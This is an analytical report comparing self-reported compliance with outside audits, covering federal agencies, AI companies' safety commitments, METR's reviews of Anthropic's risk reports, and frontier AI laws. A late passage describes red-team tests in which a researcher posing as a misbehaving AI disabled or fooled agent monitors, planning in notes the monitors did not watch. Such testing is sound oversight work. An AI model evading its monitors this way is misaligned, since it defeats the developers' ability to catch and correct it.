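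Self-ratings also rose faster than outside ones. PubKGroup's newsletter item *Government's Annual Cyber Report Shows Improvements Across the Board* lists 33 agencies in the "Managing Risk" category, a favorable overall grade, for fiscal year 2017 and 62 for 2018. The White House's *FISMA FY 2019 Annual Report to Congress* (2020) lists 72. Over roughly the same years, inspectors general rated between 22 and 30 percent of the large civilian agencies effective, with no clear rise, according to GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2022).

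Large agencies may not be typical. The inspectors general's council, CIGIE, puts the effective share across all agencies at about 60 percent in its *Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 Capstone Report, Fiscal Years 2020–2023* (2024). Having fewer systems to secure and fewer bureaus to coordinate probably helps small agencies.

Self-ratings are not always more favorable than independent assessments. The White House's *FISMA FY 2021 Annual Report to Congress* (2022) lists the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's overall CIO rating as "At Risk", while independent assessors found its program effective at level 4. The Administrative Conference of the United States has the same overall CIO rating, but its assessors gave it level 4 in all five areas. The CIO and assessor ratings use different scales.

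The inspectors' ratings are also imperfect evidence. In fiscal year 2021, the EPA scored level 3 in all five areas, and its inspector general rated it effective. The Labor Department scored level 3 in three areas and level 4 in the other two, but its inspector general rated it not effective. Inspectors may depart from the usual threshold to allow for an agency's circumstances. GAO has asked OMB for a finer scale than effective or not effective, but OMB refused. An independent rating is better evidence than a self-rating, but a self-rating that disagrees with it is not necessarily wrong.

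### A rough range

How often reported completion was substantive depends mostly on what the agency reported. When agencies reported that a simple item existed, such as an inventory or a named official, auditors almost always found that it did. Reports that an item was complete or accurate were true much less often. A quarter of the early AI inventories were complete, DHS published about half the uses it knew of, and 37 to 55 percent of the IT risk ratings proved accurate.

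The AI audits put the rate for operating safeguards at 11, 20 and 36 percent, at three agencies that were not randomly chosen. A reasonable guess is that an outsider who asked a similar agency for proof of a safeguard would get it less than half the time, and perhaps only one time in five. The share of safeguards that work must be somewhat higher, since some teams test without keeping records. Narrowing the range would take several more audits like USDA's, covering every listed system at departments with better reputations.

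### How GAO's recommendations usually fare

GAO reports that agencies and Congress typically implement more than 70 percent of its recommendations. It usually measures this four years after making them, because the work often takes that long. Comparing that rate with the 4 of 35 recommendations implemented after 19 months would be unfair to the agencies.

The AI recommendations still compare poorly with earlier GAO recommendations at a similar age. GAO's 2016 Dashboard audit made 25 recommendations. *Improving the Management of IT Acquisitions and Operations*, also from GAO, lists 14 of them, or 56 percent, as fully implemented by December 2018, two and a half years later. The AI recommendations are now three years old, and GAO's page still lists only four as implemented. To reach 70 percent by December 2027, agencies would have to close 21 more in a year, which is possible because some of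 the work is probably already finished.

GAO has closed a much larger share of an earlier set of AI recommendations. It made seven to the Defense Department in March 2022 and has closed six as implemented, largely on the basis of strategies, roadmaps and guidance. One had asked for a plan to bring users onto the Joint Common Foundation, a shared platform for building AI. The department abandoned the platform, and GAO accepted a roadmap and a memo confirming that other tools had replaced it. That was sensible, since the plan was no longer needed, but it means a high closure rate can coexist with little change in how a department runs its AI.

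### Whether documents lead to practice

Paper requirements may be worth more than these rates imply if they make substantive compliance more likely later. Naming an official gives auditors and managers someone to question, and gives that official a reason to fix problems before the next round. A published inventory lets outsiders object to its entries and gives inspectors a list to test. USDA's inspector general could find 73 unauthorized uses only because the department had listed 82 uses in its inventory.

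Security officials at 14 of 24 agencies told GAO that FISMA and its yearly reports had improved security to a great extent, and those at the other ten said to a moderate extent. But these officials' offices depend on the program, and the inspectors' ratings barely changed in the same period. The inspectors' council did find that average maturity rose between 2020 and 2023 in four of the five areas, so agencies may have improved without reaching an "effective" rating.

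Inventories have also improved, at least on paper. GAO found that the number of AI uses reported by 11 agencies nearly doubled, from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024. Totals fell at the Energy Department and NASA, where officials attributed the drop to clearer instructions on which research to exclude. GAO had criticized nine agencies a year earlier for including such research.

Agencies that have been audited more than once offer a harder test, and their results are mixed. EPA's record best supports the optimistic view. Its inspector general scored it at level 3 in every area in 2021 and 2022. It reached level 4 on 19 of 25 measures in the EPA Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the EPA's Compliance with the Federal Information Security Modernization Act* (2026). Yet EPA also told GAO that its AI inventory was fixed and never sent the file, so a weak record on one duty is a poor guide to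 performance on another.

DHS improved more slowly. GAO accepted its AI inventory on the third try, and the public now knows much more about the department's AI, but most safeguards for Mobile Fortify were unfinished at that point.

VA changed its written procedure for rating IT risk, but its practice doesn't seem to have followed. GAO had recommended in 2016 that VA consider actual risks in its IT ratings. According to the status page for GAO's *IT Dashboard* (2016), VA submitted a new procedure in September 2021, with a formula for the probability and impact of each risk, and GAO closed the recommendation. Bureaucracy Times reported that GAO then compared six of VA's April 2025 ratings with its own and found that all six understated the risk. Six projects are not many, and VA says that it considers more than the risk register, but the result suggests that adopting the kind of formula GAO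 wanted did not make VA's ratings accurate. Its security record is similar, as Jamison (2026), in *VA FISMA Audit Flags Security Gaps, Issues 19 Recommendations*, reported that VA had yet to meet all of FISMA's requirements.

The Small Business Administration had named an AI official by 2023, but three years later its AI governance board had never met. Its security program has a similar gap. Its inspector general found for fiscal year 2025 that the agency "has defined policies but it has not consistently implemented them", as quoted by FedScoop, which is almost word for word the definition of level 2.

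The Defense Department has yet to carry out one GAO recommendation from 2022, and the delay may explain some of its later trouble. GAO asked for guidance on who is responsible for what when the services work together on AI. The department expects to finish that guidance in April 2027, five years after agreeing to the recommendation. In the meantime, it produced the strategies that closed the other recommendations, and its Responsible AI council went months without meeting.

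Across the government, the share of IT ratings that matched GAO's more than doubled after agencies rewrote their procedures. This fits the optimists' case, though the two samples differ. It would fit equally well if agencies improved because they expected GAO to come back. The repeat audits can't separate the effect of a document from the effect of an auditor returning to check it, because every agency in them had both.

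## What outside checks of AI companies' safety commitments have found

The companies that build frontier AI models have made safety commitments similar to the duties in the executive orders, and like federal agencies, they mostly report on their own compliance. No public auditor has the job of grading them, as GAO does for agencies. Academics and advocacy groups score the companies from public documents. Since 2025, a few evaluators have also used internal records, with the companies' permission and largely on their terms.

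### What the companies promised

In July 2023, the Biden White House secured eight voluntary commitments from seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. They promised to:

- test their models for dangers, using both staff and outsiders;
- share information about risks with governments and one another;
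- protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run;
- reward outsiders who report flaws;
- help people recognize AI-generated images and sound;
- publish their models' capabilities, limits and safety test results;
- do research on AI's risks to society;
- support the use of AI on major problems such as climate change and cancer.

The companies said they intended to keep these promises until regulation covered the same issues. The repeal of EO 14110 did not affect them.

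In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, companies from several countries made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a framework for managing severe risks, to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds. The best-known frameworks are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Each company writes its own thresholds and can revise them.

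More recently, companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

The table sorts typical promises by verb, as for the executive orders.

| Verb | Promise | Made in | What public documents can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Join | Take part in a forum for sharing information | White House | Whether the company is a member |
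| Publish | Report capabilities and limits; publish a framework | White House; Seoul | Whether the document exists and what it covers |
| Advance | Advance safety research and privacy | White House | Examples of effort, with no clear finish line |
| Test | Have people attack the model to find dangers | White House | The company's description of its tests |
| Protect | Limit who can reach the weights | White House | The company's description of its controls |
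| Detect | Notice when AI has doubled the pace of progress | Anthropic's framework | The company's conclusion |
| Refrain | Do not build or deploy a model that is too risky | Seoul | Very little, unless the company announces that it held a model back |

Outsiders can check in minutes whether a company has kept a commitment to "join" or "publish" something. For most of the other commitments, public documents provide only evidence that counts as a "statement" on the five-level scale, because a company's description of its own test is still self-attestation.

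### Scores for the White House commitments

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 signatories. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators drawn from their wording, and two of them separately scored every company on every indicator. They used only what the companies had published by the end of 2024, excluding leaks, press reports and outside analyses. A company got no point on an indicator if its documents fell short or if they found no relevant documents.

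The two scorers agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 76 percent, and the whole team settled the rest. Both scorers used the same criteria, so the amount of disagreement suggests that the wording of the commitments may be unclear.

The companies scored 53 percent on average. OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points (83 percent), followed by Anthropic (80 percent), Google (77 percent) and Microsoft (73 percent). Apple came last with 13 percent, though it had signed less than six months before the cutoff.

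The results for individual indicators are more informative than the totals:

| Indicator | Companies credited, of 16 |
|---|---|
| Joined a forum for sharing information | 16 |
| Reported the model's capabilities | 16 |
| Shared information with other companies | 9 |
| Belonged to a forum that shares information on risks | 7 |
| Shared information with the government | 2 |
| Tested for every kind of risk named in the commitments | 2 |
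| Had a program to detect insider threats | 1 |
| Supported efforts to help citizens understand AI | 0 |

As in the audits of agencies, companies scored higher on the easier items. All 16 got the point for joining a forum because they belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, then the government's center for testing advanced models. Wang and colleagues were not convinced that members used the consortium to share information on risks, so they gave the point for sharing it to only seven companies, mostly for belonging to an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum. They were stricter here than GAO had been with the Chief AI Officers' council.

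Companies scored highest, at 92 percent, on the commitment to label AI-generated images and sound. But half of the companies made no models that produce either, and they received full credit for that reason. Leaving out this commitment's four indicators would lower the overall average from 53 percent to about 47 percent.

Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, and the three highest scorers each got two of the three possible points. The paper gives the average as 17 percent in its abstract and 22.9 percent in its results, but only the 17 percent figure fits the companies' scores. Companies also scored poorly on the commitment to reward outsiders who report flaws, averaging 34 percent, with eight companies at zero.

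Some scores were generous. Meta got credit for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organizations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse. Wang and colleagues gave credit for a constructive step even when a company's other conduct worked against that step, because the commitment was too vague to support a stricter test.

### Objections to scoring companies on disclosure

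Companies can object that only the commitment on public reporting required them to publish evidence. A company may guard its model weights well without saying so publicly. Anthropic argues that it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it could help malicious actors and some, such as details of its training and computing power, is commercially sensitive. A company may also need permission to reveal what it told a government or a competitor.

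Wang and colleagues accept much of this objection. It explains the low scores on weight security fairly well, but not the low scores on rewards for reporting flaws. A reward works only if outsiders know about it, so if researchers can't find one, it probably doesn't exist or isn't working.

Another objection is that the commitments may not have applied to some of the models scored. The July 2023 commitments covered only models more powerful than any then available, and the September version covered models more powerful than the signatory's own best. The study scored each company's flagship model as of December 2024, so a company whose models lagged behind the leaders could argue that the commitments required little or nothing of it. Some signatories barely develop models at all, and the authors agree that a promise to protect model weights suits those companies poorly.

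Companies can disclose more without giving away secrets. OpenAI and Microsoft each got credit for saying that they keep a secure research environment with access controls, which is of little use to a thief. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report on their actions six months after making a commitment, partly to show whether the commitment changed what they did. The scores do not measure this, because many companies would have tested their models without a promise to the White House.

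OpenAI's score of 83 percent therefore means that it had published adequate evidence on 25 of 30 points. It may have kept more of its promises than that. It may also have kept fewer, since much of the evidence was its own description of its work.

### Grades for frameworks and preparation

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that called in 2023 for a pause in training the most powerful models, regularly publishes grades for AI companies. In the July 2026 edition of its *AI Safety Index*, outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. The averages below convert the letter grades to the US grade-point scale, which runs from 4.0 for an A to 0 for an F.

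| Area | Indicators | Best grade | Companies with an F | Average of nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information sharing | 10 | B+ | 0 | 1.6 |
| Current harms | 9 | B- | 2 | 1.3 |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | B- | 2 | 1.2 |
| Risk assessment | 6 | C+ | 4 | 1.0 |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | B | 4 | 1.0 |
| Existential safety | 4 | D+ | 6 | 0.4 |

eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) gives the overall scores of the top three: 2.66 for Anthropic, 2.28 for OpenAI and 2.01 for Google DeepMind. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

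Companies again did best at disclosure and worst at existential safety, which means preparing for AI that could threaten humanity's survival. These grades are not compliance rates, because the experts judge companies partly on what they think a responsible developer should do, whether or not the company promised it. The low grades on existential safety may simply reflect the experts holding companies to a higher standard there. eWeek adds that the grades do not certify how safely any particular model performs.

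The grades for frameworks are the most relevant to the Seoul commitments. Anyone tracking those commitments can confirm that a company has published a framework and check whether it includes thresholds and a promise to stop. But they usually have to rely on the company's own account of whether it measures its models against the thresholds and would act on a bad result.

Outside testing can provide somewhat better evidence. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranks OpenAI first in risk assessment, partly because OpenAI works with a range of outside testers. These testers can at least confirm that a test took place, though the company still decides which models they see and for how long.

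### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates frontier models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports on the risks of its own models. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR worked from both redacted and unredacted drafts. It agreed with Anthropic that there was little risk of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 acting on their own in ways that could contribute to a later catastrophe.

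In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report did not adequately support its conclusion that there was little risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models automating AI research. METR doubted the report's survey evidence because it had found in earlier research that respondents to similar surveys gave poorly calibrated answers. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research well before it could do all of the work. The updated review accounts for changes METR expected Anthropic to make to the report.

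That possibility became the main issue in the next report, which Anthropic published in August 2026. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares the public wording with the private version that METR read:

| Source | Estimate of how much faster Anthropic was moving |
|---|---|
| Public report, August | Significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2" |
| Private version | Just below 2, and more likely too high than too low, but "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall" |
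| METR's calculation from one indicator in the private version | 1.97 |
| METR's own assessment, as of October | About 2; neither 1.3 nor 3 would be surprising |

The public statement that the figure was "less than two" matched Anthropic's best estimate, so it was not false. But readers could not have known that the estimate was close to 2 or that Anthropic thought the true figure might be higher. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. An auditor who checked only whether the report covered the subject would have passed the report.

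The private version of the report is better evidence than METR's October figure that Anthropic's August statement understated the speed-up. METR's figure covers a later date and measures how fast the models were improving compared with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) describes the public report as comparing the speed of Anthropic's research with what it would have been without AI.

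*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes a threshold in the version of Anthropic's framework in force since July 2026. Anthropic meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause. The reviewers in METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's "early warning threshold", evidently this one.

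Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the project, concluded from the published assessment that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. In early November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on November 10, it said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. Either observation or expectation is enough, so a company can meet this threshold without conceding that its earlier reports were wrong.

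### What METR saw and what Anthropic removed

METR did its own assessment alongside the review. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that a METR team equivalent to about 2.5 full-time staff spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic between August and October. The team held about 15 interviews and examined data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. It saw test scores for unreleased models but did not request or receive access to the models themselves, and Anthropic could decline individual requests.

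The main measure was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Scores since October 2025 had risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR attributed perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI but called this judgment substantially uncertain. Anthropic's staff did not agree on AI's share. An auditor would therefore struggle to say exactly when Anthropic crossed a threshold that depends on both the speed of progress and its cause.

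Readers cannot check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The evaluators disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress, forecasts, and details of what might slow the research down. METR could state where a redaction mattered but could not publish the redacted material. It wrote that this left readers relying on its judgment "much more than would be ideal."

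Anthropic told METR that it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for Anthropic's scaling policy, responded publicly that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. According to Brinsa, McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them because the details could speed up other developers and were commercially sensitive.

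This is a reasonable argument for withholding some details, since a faster race could be dangerous as well as bad for Anthropic. But Anthropic has a commercial interest in secrecy, and it decided what to redact. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) wanted fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of getting the report. He also backed a proposal that Congress subpoena the company.

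Anthropic also dropped one planned check midway, before METR had reached a conclusion about how the company divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. The right entry for this check is "could not determine", as it is for agencies that refused GAO access.

METR disclosed two pressures on its independence. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticized redactions. It took no payment from Anthropic, though it used free computing credits for the analysis.

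### Other reviews, and tests of working safeguards

The terms of access have varied a lot, even at one company. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions. METR had ten business days of access to test Claude Opus 5.5 before its September release, and Anthropic could edit the summary. METR (2026) cautioned that it had not set out to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies, so citing the test as proof that Anthropic kept its commitments would go beyond what METR claimed.

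These reviews all examined a company's arguments or its models' abilities. A few others tested whether safeguards work, which is closer to what inspectors general do at their best. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes a researcher who spent weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors its AI agents for severe misbehavior. The researcher played the role of a misbehaving AI and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort.

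The researcher had planned the attacks in notes that the monitoring software did not watch. An AI would have to plan in text that the monitors could read, and METR judged that they would have caught it almost immediately. Testing the safeguard in operation gave a more precise answer than a "yes" on a form could. The safeguard would probably work against the models of that time, but partly because those models had to plan where the monitors could see it.

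According to Bot Mutiny, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, ran a three-week exercise at OpenAI and found vulnerabilities in the system that monitored the company's internal agents up to July 21, 2026. OpenAI says it has patched the ones that affected its live system, but METR has not verified this.

The broadest comparison so far is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR stated that, except where noted otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Inside access therefore does not always require as much redaction as in the November assessment, though the information requested for that assessment was more sensitive.

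Anthropic appears in most of these reviews largely because it has given outsiders more access. Companies that outsiders have not reviewed in the same depth might have done better or worse, so the extra criticism of Anthropic does not show that its reports are less accurate than those of other companies.

Companies can also find failures themselves. In the August report, Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers for chemical and biological misuse, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a personal blog post. The admission is believable because it went against the company's interest. For most of a year, Anthropic could have stated in good faith that a safeguard was working when part of it was not.

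In September 2026, Anthropic announced that it would bring in evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture, whose tasks would include verifying that it keeps its safety commitments. The company acknowledged in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that no standards exist for what such evaluators should see or how they should report. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) notes that Anthropic will pay Accenture, even though Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better. Auditors who depend on the audited company for income have a reason to be lenient, a problem Anthropic evidently recognizes.

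### When companies change their commitments

A company can also revise a promise before anyone has tested it, much as the repeal of EO 14110 ended unfinished duties. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers said that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or eliminated earlier commitments to pause development, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). In February 2026, Anthropic removed its unilateral pause commitments, which are promises to stop when a company cannot make a model safe enough, whatever its competitors do.

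The main argument for dropping a promise to pause is that a company that pauses alone may give the lead to a less careful one. The pause would then hurt the company badly without making anyone safer. On this view, companies should slow down only if they all do. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for the whole industry to slow down, which fits this reasoning.

Critics can reply that the companies already faced competition when they made these promises, and that a promise to stop is most valuable when stopping is expensive. If companies drop the promise as stopping becomes expensive, outsiders had little reason to rely on it. Axios took the index as a sign that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a durable replacement.

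All four companies also signed the Seoul commitments, which include a promise not to develop or deploy a model if they cannot keep its risks below their thresholds. The promise has no exception for competition, but each company sets its own thresholds and can comply by raising them.

A company that deletes a pause commitment can truthfully report full compliance with the commitments that remain. Reviewers should therefore keep dated copies of each company's framework, as they would with agencies' inventories, and record which promises disappeared and when. It also matters whether the company deleted a promise long before it would have applied or shortly before.

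Some revisions add duties. Anthropic's first periodic Risk Report covered February 2026, the month it dropped the pause commitments. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, was skeptical of these reports at first but changed his mind after the August edition, because Anthropic had disclosed a lot that it did not have to, some of it alarming. Anthropic now discloses more about its risks, though it promises less about when it will stop. Outsiders can check disclosures much more easily than promises to stop, but disclosures do less to prevent harm unless someone acts on them.

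## Deciding how far to rely on a company's own statement of compliance

When an AI company says it has kept a safety commitment, readers usually have no independent inspection to check the statement against. The audits of federal agencies are one guide, but AI companies differ from those agencies in ways that could make their statements more or less reliable.

### From agencies to companies

Federal agencies have reported incomplete inventories as complete and projects as safer than auditors judged them to be, even though permanent auditors have a legal right to see their records. AI companies mostly face no such auditor, but this doesn't by itself show that their statements are at least as unreliable.

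The agencies' record shows that the prospect of an audit is not enough to make self-reports accurate. We can't conclude from it that companies' reports are less accurate, because that would assume companies and agencies are alike except for the auditor.

Some agencies lacked the money and skilled staff to run safeguards, while the leading AI companies employ many of the people who know most about testing their models. A company that promises a test can probably carry it out, and a shortage of experts would be a poor excuse for skipping it. But auditors also blamed the agencies' failures on haste and unclear ownership, which can also affect rich companies. A company racing a competitor to release a model may feel more pressure to rush or skip tests than the Agriculture Department did.

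Companies also differ from federal agencies in scale. GAO's 2023 audit covered 23 agencies, some with hundreds of AI uses spread across many bureaus. A frontier developer has one main kind of product and a limited number of major releases a year, so it is unlikely to lose track of a flagship model. The percentages from the federal audits therefore can't be applied to companies. Companies should also be easier to check, since a reviewer could examine every major release. However, a good average is less reassuring when there are only a few companies, because even if four out of five test their models properly, the fifth can still release a dangerous one.

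Companies also face legal risks that agencies do not. A company can be sued for securities fraud if it misleads investors, and it can be prosecuted if it knowingly makes a false statement to a federal agency. An agency that overstates its progress to OMB faces no shareholder lawsuits or fines.

Liability should make deliberate lies less common, but it is less useful against the errors that auditors found at agencies, which seemed to come mostly from neglect, old data and poor instructions. The eleven-month gap in Anthropic's misuse classifiers also appears to have been unintentional. Anthropic made its plainest statement about reaching its threshold for faster AI research in a securities filing, which may mean that liability made it more careful. But METR had just published an outside estimate, which could equally be the reason.

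On balance, the federal audits are useful for deciding what to ask companies, but they are a poor basis for estimating how often companies' statements of compliance are wrong. A company's unverified claim that a safeguard works should count as unproven, but not as probably false.

### Defense contractors and their cybersecurity

Defense contractors are a closer comparison than agencies, because they are private firms that vouch for their own compliance to win business. They can also owe triple damages under the False Claims Act if they knowingly make a false claim for federal money.

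Many defense contractors hold controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret. Their contracts require them to protect it with controls from a federal standard, NIST SP 800-171. One such control is multifactor authentication, which requires users to prove their identity with more than a password. For years the Defense Department largely took contractors' word that they had put the controls in place.

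At the Secretary of Defense's request, the DoD Office of Inspector General checked those assurances. It selected 26 of the 12,075 contractors with contracts worth at least $1 million and assessed the security controls at nine of them. Inside Defense reported in July 2019 that contractors did not consistently implement the required controls, and that the military services and defense agencies had no process for verifying that they did. The sample was not random, so it can't be used to estimate a failure rate for the other contractors, but it shows that legal liability had not been enough to ensure compliance, even among firms with large contracts.

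A later audit, of academic and research contractors, found that the buyer can also be wrong. The auditors recommended that a Pentagon research office make sure one contractor protected sensitive data on its workstations and removable drives. The office's acting director disagreed, saying the contractor had already implemented the requirements. The DoD Office of Inspector General replied that the contractor relied on physical security, which was not enough to reduce the threat from insiders. The acting director may have sincerely believed the claim, but repeating the contractor's assurance added no evidence for it. The auditors recommended that contracting officers verify the controls themselves.

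The department has since moved toward outside certification. Version 2.0 of its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), announced in November 2021, sets stricter assessments for contractors with more sensitive information. According to MeriTalk, Level 2 covers 110 requirements, and an outside firm must assess contractors with information critical to national security before they can win a contract.

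That makes the quality of the outside firms important. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the DoD’s Process for Authorizing Third-Party Organizations* (2025) examined how the department makes sure that these firms are qualified. Reuters' *DoD audit flags weaknesses in cybersecurity certification vetting, heightening compliance risks* (2026) reports that the auditors found the department had not effectively implemented its procedures for confirming that assessors met every requirement before authorizing them. A contractor's certificate is weaker evidence if nobody has properly checked the firm that issued it, though an unqualified assessor could still do good work.

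### The secure-software form

The government tried self-attestation on a larger scale with software. Davis Wright Tremaine's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements, Directs Agency-Led and Risk-Based Approach* (2026) traces the policy to President Biden's EO 14028. The National Institute of Standards and Technology responded with a framework for secure software development. In memos of 2022 and 2023, OMB told agencies to have their software vendors state that they followed this guidance. The government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, designed a common form and set up a central repository for the statements.

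On January 23, 2026, OMB rescinded both memos through M-26-05. Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026) quotes OMB's complaint about "unproven and burdensome software accounting processes that prioritized compliance over genuine security investments". OMB also argued that the mandate kept agencies from tailoring requirements to their needs and did not account for insecure hardware. Agencies can still use the form but no longer have to, according to Morrison Foerster's *OMB Relaxes Federal Contractor Software Attestation Requirements* (2026).

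OMB's main complaint was, in effect, that the form produced checklist compliance. This is plausible, since a vendor could sign the form without changing how it wrote software. But OMB's memo is only four paragraphs long, and calling the form "unproven" does not show that it failed. The government would have needed to compare a sample of signed forms with vendors' practices to learn how many of the forms were accurate.

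The claim about burden is open to doubt. Steve Lipner heads SAFECode, a software security industry group that might be expected to welcome less paperwork. But he wrote in *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation* that the group had not found the form especially burdensome, because a company with a mature security program would produce most of the evidence anyway. His main concern was that the form covered only some of the practices in the federal framework. If he is right, the form mainly burdened vendors with weak security programs, the ones it was most useful to identify.

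In response to weak self-attestation, the Defense Department added outside assessors, while OMB made the statement optional and let each agency decide what assurance it wanted. Agencies with good security staff might now ask better questions than those on the form, but agencies without such staff might ask none.

### What the new laws let outsiders check

Three states and the European Union now have rules that make some frontier safety commitments mandatory. The state laws cover models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and place the heaviest duties on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue.

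| Rule | Who attests | Who can look | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | The developer | The public sees published documents; a state emergency office receives confidential risk summaries | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The developer | The public; a new office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
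| Illinois SB 315, audits from January 2028 | The developer and an independent auditor | The auditor sees unredacted material; the public and the state receive a redacted report | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| EU code of practice, enforcement of the underlying law since August 2026 | The developer, with outside evaluators in many cases | The EU's AI Office, which can request access to the model | €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

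The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and comply with it, which makes previously voluntary promises enforceable. But each developer still writes its own framework, and vague commitments are hard to violate. A developer that makes a material change must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. This would at least expose a deleted commitment, though it would not prevent the deletion.

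California also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework. The ban exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. Legislators added this exemption during the bill's passage and also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California Assembly analysis. The bill history in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) shows that an earlier draft would have required yearly independent audits from 2030, but the final law does not require them. The attorney general can sue, and could presumably then demand records, but would first need a reason to suspect a violation. A whistleblower could supply one, since the law protects employees who work on these risks if they report a violation.

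The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* follows California's law closely, with one small difference in wording that may prove useful. New York requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it handles each subject in its framework, while California requires only a description of how the developer "approaches" it. New York also creates a permanent office, funded by developers, to administer the law. That office could develop the expertise to notice a thin answer, but the act still mainly requires developers to publish and report. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that an amendment cut the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to the present amounts.

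The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* goes further than either. It requires a large developer to hire a third party every year to audit whether it has substantially complied with the law's requirements, which include following its own framework. The auditor gets all the materials reasonably necessary for the audit, but the company may insist that they be read on its premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the company's payment to the auditor cannot depend on the result. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

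These terms address several problems with voluntary reviews. A company can't cancel the audit because it dislikes the likely findings, and its auditor must explain any material deviation. But the company still chooses its auditor, who therefore faces the same pressure to be lenient as Accenture does in its arrangement with Anthropic. Under the law, the auditor also checks whether the company followed its framework, not whether the framework was any good.

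Auditors may be hard to find. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) warns that financial auditors may not know enough about AI safety, while safety researchers may lack audit experience or sufficient independence. The industry's Frontier Model Forum (2025) observed that few organizations could do rigorous outside assessments and that the lack of technical standards made assessors' methods inconsistent. Illinois requires "demonstrated competence" but creates no body to license auditors, so it could face the same trouble as the Pentagon's certification program.

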